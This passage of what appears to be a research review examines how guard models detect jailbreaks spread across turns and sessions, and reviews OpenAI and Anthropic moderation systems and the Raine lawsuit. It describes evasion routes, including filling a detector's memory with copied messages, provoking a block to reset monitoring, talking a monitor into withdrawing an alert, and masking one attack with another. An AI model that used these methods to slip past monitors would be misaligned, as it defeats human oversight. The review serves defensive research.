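where $\lor$ puts a 1 wherever at least one session has a 1. Magnet flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of the capabilities that any listed attack requires.

The reported percentages fit a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. The counts below and Magnet's precision are calculated on that basis.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
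|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Combining sessions clearly helps, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector with 20 messages, too few to rank one above the other.

Isak and Dressman then copied the messages of one attack session up to 25 times. The detector that remembers 20 messages had a recall of 59% without extra copies, 71% with 15 copies, 44% with 20 and 43% with 25. The sudden drop at 20 copies fits the size of the memory, because 20 copies of one message can fill it completely. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%. Copies can't remove anything from its inventory, so this variation probably comes from chance or from inconsistent readings by the language model.

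The test used a sample of 100 attacks, so differences of a few points mean little. The starting recall of 59% is also well below the 72% in the main comparison, which suggests either that these attacks were harder or that the verdicts vary between runs. Isak and Dressman are inconsistent about ordinary dilution. They claim in the introduction that added harmless sessions weaken the detector with 20 messages, but in the results they describe all three detectors as barely affected.

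All the copies came from the same attack as the messages they displaced, and Chen and colleagues' control with a repeated passage has the same limitation. If a dialogue contained two attacks, messages from the more obvious one could fill the 20 places in the same way. The detector would still flag the user, and conversation recall would look excellent, but the model that gives the verdict would never receive the less obvious attack.

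Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results are weak evidence against masking. They tested lists with explicit harm, implicit harm or a mixture of both. For Qwen2.5 and Mistral, performance on the mixture was close to the average of the other two. If explicit sentences had strongly masked implicit ones, performance on the mixture should have been lower. But they don't report recall for each type within the mixture, so a gain on explicit sentences could have offset a loss on implicit ones.

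Training can also make a detector worse at handling evidence in several places. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to rely on several stretches of text instead of a few alarming words. They added a penalty for uneven scores, which helped reduce false alarms on harmless exchanges. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse. They suggest this is because harmful evidence can lie in separate regions, such as a request and a later elaboration, and the penalty suppresses it.

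### One plan, several plans or ordinary work

Unlike a single "unsafe" label, Magnet's inventory can tell some plans apart. If experts had written one list for finding the party's location and another for finding out the present, the inventory could show that a user had all three items on the first list and two of three on the second.

But the inventory doesn't record how often a capability appeared, when it appeared or whom it was for. If the user were trying to spoil two parties, both plans would mark the same items, so the inventory would look the same as for one party. Magnet also can't detect a plan that no expert has listed. None of the scenarios combines two plans, so Magnet hasn't been tested even on the easier case of two plans on different lists.

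Ordinary work could also look like a planned attack. In an example from Isak and Dressman, a phishing attack might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A freelance web developer could ask for all three within a year, for three different clients. If the language model marks these as harmful capabilities, the inventory will list everything the attack requires, with no record that the jobs were unrelated.

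This problem gets worse with time because items never leave the inventory. As an invented example, suppose an attack has four components, each of which appears by chance in 1% of harmless sessions, and Magnet flags a user who has at least two. If these appearances are independent, Magnet would flag 5% of harmless users after 10 sessions and 86% after 100. An operator could let old items expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire before continuing.

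In the actual test, Magnet flagged about 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. Those scenarios came from WildChat conversations and from attacks that had failed to produce enough harmful material. They poorly represent years of work by people whose jobs involve login pages and bulk email.

Another approach is to sort messages by goal before judging them. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to place questions that serve the same goal close together, even when their topics differ. For example, questions about ticket security, home printing and resale websites could all serve a plan to sell fake concert tickets. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the closest earlier questions, and a guard judges them as a group.

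To test the sorting, Liao and colleagues mixed 2,005 questions from 334 goals, half of them harmful, into 50,000 real user queries. The table shows how often the closest match to a question came from the same goal.

| Added to the 50,000 queries | Closest match has the same goal |
|---|---|
| No further competitors | 95.7% |
| All questions from 24 other goals | 91.0% |
| Five similar questions from other goals, chosen for each question | 77.2% |
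| Both | 77.2% |

Adding many other goals caused few extra errors, but adding similar goals caused many more. The errors were mainly on harmful goals. With both kinds of goals added, the five retrieval models that Liao and colleagues compared found a correct match for 51% to 62% of questions from harmful goals, against 88% to 96% for harmless ones. The researchers used their own model to choose similar questions specifically to be confusing, so errors should be less common in ordinary traffic. But two attacks on closely related subjects could easily be this similar.

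A separate test without the 50,000 queries partly shows how such errors affect the guard's verdict. A guard based on Llama 3.1 judged each question together with five retrieved ones. It caught 76.5% of questions from harmful goals and flagged 9.0% of those from harmless goals. When the five added questions were known to share the same goal, it caught 77.5%, and precision rose from 91.2% to 94.9%, which implies that it flagged about 5% of questions from harmless goals. So mixing in questions from other goals mostly seems to cause false alarms. Liao and colleagues warn that the system could block harmless users by combining unrelated past questions into an apparently harmful plan.

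Merging could also cause the guard to miss attacks when a dialogue contains two of them. Liao and colleagues instruct the guard to label a group harmless if its questions cover clearly unrelated topics and share no task, which is a sensible protection against bad matches. But if a group contains three questions from one harmful plan and three from another, the guard might find no common task and let both plans through. Liao and colleagues didn't test such groups.

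### After the first alarm

It is hard to decide what a stateful detector should do with its memory after a block. Suppose a detector counts fragments separately for each goal and raises an alarm at three. The user alternates between the hall and the present, and the third question about the hall triggers a block on the fifth turn. By then, the user has also asked two questions about the present. If the operator clears the detector's memory so that the user can start afresh, the detector counts the third question about the present as the first and misses the second attack. An attacker could provoke a block on purpose to get this reset.

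No study seems to have measured whether an operator's own reset of a monitor erases evidence of a different attack. Shen and colleagues' tests of TurnGate end at the first block, so nothing can follow it. Azarafrooz's benchmark is configured to add a final session to about 15% of its attack scenarios, in which the attacker describes the earlier activity as an authorised drill and asks the monitor to withdraw its alert. If the monitor complies, the benchmark counts a miss. This tests whether an attacker can persuade a monitor to withdraw an alert, but not the effect of an operator's reset.

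If the operator keeps the memory instead, the risk of tainting increases. For example, a detector might use the decaying sum with $\lambda = 0.8$ and an alarm threshold of 0.7. If an attack on the first turn scores 1.0 and every harmless turn after it scores 0.1, the sums for the next five turns are 0.900, 0.820, 0.756, 0.705 and 0.664. The detector therefore flags the first four harmless turns because of one attack. SpecGuard's alarms stay on permanently, so an operator who blocked every message while an alarm was on would block the rest of the conversation.

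The duration of this effect depends heavily on how quickly the memory fades. He and colleagues smooth their probe's score after every token with

$$\hat z_t = 0.1\,\bar z_t + 0.9\,\hat z_{t-1}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score of the latest 16 tokens. The weight of an old score halves about every seven tokens, so this smoothing would have almost no effect on a harmless message a hundred tokens later. A memory that fades this fast can't connect the fragments of a spread attack either, though the assistant's internal signals may still carry information from earlier turns. He and colleagues' tests don't measure false alarms on harmless turns after an attack.

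### An experiment that would measure the condition

Researchers could measure all four failures with pairs of attacks, A and B, and a harmless twin of each. A twin has the same topics and length as its attack but no harmful goal. For each pair, they would build four conversations, each with 24 user turns and the same number of topic changes: A with B, A with the twin of B, B with the twin of A, and the two twins together. If the guard catches A less often when it appears with B than with the twin of B, B must be responsible.

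A conversation with two attacks also contains more harmful text than a conversation with one. To separate the effect of the extra text from that of the number of goals, the researchers would add a fifth version, in which A is followed by a second attack with the same goal. They would then repeat the comparison with consecutive and interleaved attacks, and with two explicit attacks, two attacks spread over several turns, and one of each.

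Some of the harmless conversations should look suspicious as a whole. Azarafrooz's benchmark has 14 such scenarios alongside 14 ordinary harmless ones. In one type, a long run of routine approvals is followed by a final request for approval that is also legitimate.

The guard would output a verdict and the suspected goal after every turn, so that the researchers could match each alarm to an attack. They would set its threshold to flag 5% of the conversations made of two twins and use the same threshold everywhere. In one run, they would only log the alarms. In two others, they would replace blocked answers with refusals and let the conversation continue, clearing the guard's memory after a block in one run and keeping it in the other.

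The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look in the run that keeps the memory. Each row represents 100 conversations, and the last column gives the share of harmless turns flagged after the first block.

| Conversation | Conversation recall | Attacks caught | Per-attack recall | Later harmless turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spread attack and a harmless twin, interleaved | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60% | 3% |
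| Two spread attacks, consecutive | 78% | 100 of 200 | 50% | 5% |
| Two spread attacks, interleaved | 64% | 76 of 200 | 38% | 8% |
| One explicit and one spread attack, interleaved | 92% | 106 of 200 | 53% | 8% |

The guard's conversation recall is highest in the last row, but suppose the 106 attacks it caught there were 90 explicit ones and 16 spread ones. Recall for the same spread attacks was 60% next to a harmless twin, so a fall to 16% would be strong evidence of masking. If the guard often named one combined goal for two attacks, or did much worse when they were interleaved, merging would be the likely cause. If the cause were lost state, recall for the second attack would be lower only in the run that clears the memory. To measure tainting, the researchers would compare the last column with the same turns in conversations made of two twins. If the guard flagged 0.5% of these turns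 in the twin conversations and 8% after a block, most of the later false alarms would come from the earlier attack.

The experiment would need roughly 400 attacks per condition to reliably distinguish 60% recall from 50%, or fewer if the analysis compares results for the same attack across versions. Recorded messages would be enough for the run that only logs alarms, but the other two runs would need a live or simulated attacker who can respond to refusals.

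## What deployed moderation systems show

Nobody has published an experiment like that, but some evidence comes from systems already in use. Developers describe what text their moderation systems check, and they or their critics occasionally report a failure. These accounts can show which unit of text a guard judged and that something went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because unnoticed attacks aren't counted.

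### What each verdict covers

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint that takes text or images and returns scores. Its reference page lists two parameters, the input and the choice of moderation model. The input can be one string, a list of strings or a list of text and image objects. Neither parameter identifies a conversation, so the endpoint has no documented way to connect a message with earlier ones. A developer who wants a verdict on a whole conversation has to join the messages into one text, or store each message's scores and aggregate them.

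Developers can also request moderation together with an answer from one of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, they then get one result for the model's input and one for its output. A chat model's input often includes earlier messages, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the guide whether the moderation model reads the messages as one text, scores them separately or reads only the latest. That choice changed detection considerably in the replay studies.

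Each result contains a yes-or-no flag and scores between 0 and 1 for 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. No category covers attempted jailbreaks, so a harmless-looking question in an attack spread over many turns may not fit any of them.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the moderation scores as signals for their own policy instead of automatic blocking decisions, so developers who want to add up scores across turns have to do it themselves. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, a running sum with a fixed threshold could raise more or fewer alarms. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores. If the application counts the error as zero, that turn adds nothing to the sum.

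The table compares OpenAI's service with three other systems.

| System | What it reads | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint, called separately | Whatever the developer submits | That submission |
| OpenAI's moderation, requested with an answer | The model's input and output | One result for each |
| Llama Guard 4 | The conversation | The last message |
| Qwen3Guard (the version without streaming) | The dialogue so far | The latest query or response |
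| Anthropic's exchange classifier | The preceding conversation and the answer so far | The answer in progress |

None of these systems gives a verdict on the whole conversation by default. The last three read earlier turns, so they could catch an attack spread over many turns if its final step looks harmful given the earlier ones. If the dialogue contains two attacks, the operator gets alarms on separate messages and has to work out which belong to the same attack.

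### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's first classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. After finding weaknesses in this approach, Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier, which checks a prompt and its answer together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half when people tried to break the system, but needed 50% more computation.

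This is good evidence that a guard works better when it is given the request along with the answer, but weaker evidence that a long history helps. Although the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe also receives earlier turns, the improvement could come mostly from the latest prompt.

To save compute, Anthropic added a lightweight probe as a first stage. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the stronger classifier. An attack spread over many turns therefore reaches the stronger classifier only if the probe flags the exchange at some turn.

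In one month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If errors were independent, it would wrongly refuse at least one query in about 2.5% of harmless 50-query conversations. Live traffic is good for measuring false alarms because nearly all of it is harmless. It also avoids the problem Sheta and colleagues had when their threshold failed on real WildChat conversations.

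Anthropic also reports a "detection rate of 0.005 per thousand queries". This is the rate at which its testers found high-risk vulnerabilities, not recall, so lower is better. They found one in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand, over more than 1,700 hours. Anthropic doesn't report how many turns the attempts took or whether any conversation contained several attacks.

Recall is much harder to measure in live traffic. Suppose a guard flags 1,000 conversations among ten million, and reviewers confirm 800 of them as attacks. If the guard missed 200 others, its recall is 80%. If it missed 9,200, its recall is 8%, but the operator's log of flagged conversations is the same in both cases. To tell the difference, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain about nine attacks in the second case and none in the first.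 Reviewers would also need to recognise an attack spread over many turns.

### OpenAI's account of long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of an assistant that first refers a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

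OpenAI's explanation is that parts of the assistant's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. OpenAI describes a different fault in the separate classifiers that block the assistant's answers. They sometimes underestimated how severe the content was, and OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds. The statement is therefore often relevant to products that use guard models, but it isn't evidence that a guard model itself gets worse as a conversation grows.

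Most of what OpenAI has published since then also measures the assistant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The table gives some of OpenAI's reported scores on its "production benchmarks", where 1 is the best possible score.

| Category | August version | October version |
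|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Illicit, violent | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Illicit, nonviolent | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so a score of 0.800 doesn't mean a one-in-five failure rate among ordinary users. Each category has only one average, so the results also don't show whether performance falls as a conversation gets longer.

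According to The Decoder, OpenAI claims that the updated model is over 95% reliable in longer conversations. This would be a strong result if it means that 95% of conversations contain no failure. If it instead means that 95% of individual answers are acceptable, only about 36% of conversations with twenty answers would be free of failures, assuming errors are independent.

In February, OpenAI announced new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It reported results in May in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), after training the assistant to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation and use them to interpret later requests. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

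OpenAI gives neither the starting rates nor the number of turns. If 50% is a relative gain in the share of safe responses, that share was at most 67% before the update, since a higher share would have risen past 100%. If the gain is in percentage points, the share was at most 50%. In both cases, the assistant had failed at least a third of these tests, which OpenAI designed to be difficult. But if 50% means that unsafe responses fell by half, the starting rate could have been anything.

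The same update added a form of memory between chats. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and ChatGPT uses later when they are relevant. This resembles a stateful detector, but the notes inform the assistant's answer instead of producing a separate verdict. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

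In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect how the assistant treats later, harmless messages. However, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. As of May 2026, the work covered only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where planned jailbreaks are a larger concern.

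OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in high-severity cases where the risk comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. That describes a spread attack fairly well, but the comparison doesn't establish how often Astra still fails. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to tests of long conversations.

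### The flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The most detailed public claims about what happened to individual moderation flags in a deployed product come from a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. The case concerns self-harm, not a planned jailbreak, and is relevant to guard models only because it raises the question of whether any person or system added up the flags.

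In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. They allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The last image their son uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, despite months of earlier warning signs.

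If these figures are right, even a simple rule that alerts a reviewer after ten flagged messages in a week would have triggered before April, regardless of the last image's score. But the complaint covers only one user, which is not enough to establish whether such a rule would be practical. Other people may send many flagged messages because they write fiction, work in health care or are recovering from an earlier crisis. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If a rule wrongly selected one in a thousand of them each week, reviewers would have about 900,000 cases a week.

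The source of the scores also matters. Edelson PC describes the public moderation endpoint as a core component of ChatGPT that ran behind every conversation. If OpenAI recorded the flags at the time, it had the evidence and didn't act on it. If someone calculated the flags later from the chat logs, they show only what the classifier would have flagged.

The parents also allege that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations for signs of growing distress. OpenAI's August 2025 statement gives this some support, since it describes sending the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team of human reviewers. But that process was for a different kind of harm, and the statement came four months after Raine's death.

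Edelson PC also uses the original GPT-5 system card to argue that OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o, the model Raine used, on conversations rather than single prompts. GPT-4o reportedly scored 100% for handling single-prompt requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in a later test with several rounds of messages. The complaint doesn't establish that both tests used the same requests. If the later requests were also harder, conversation length accounts for only part of the drop. Like OpenAI's other figures, these scores measure the assistant, not the moderation classifier.

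OpenAI disputes the parents' account. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. It doesn't address the flags. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company says that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had violated its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

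The two accounts are compatible on the narrow question of whether any system acts on accumulated messages. An assistant can respond to each of a hundred messages with a referral to help while no system acts on the total.

No trial has tested the allegations. In February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy approved a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raine case is among them (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last years. In August, Judge Ethan P. Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead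 the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).
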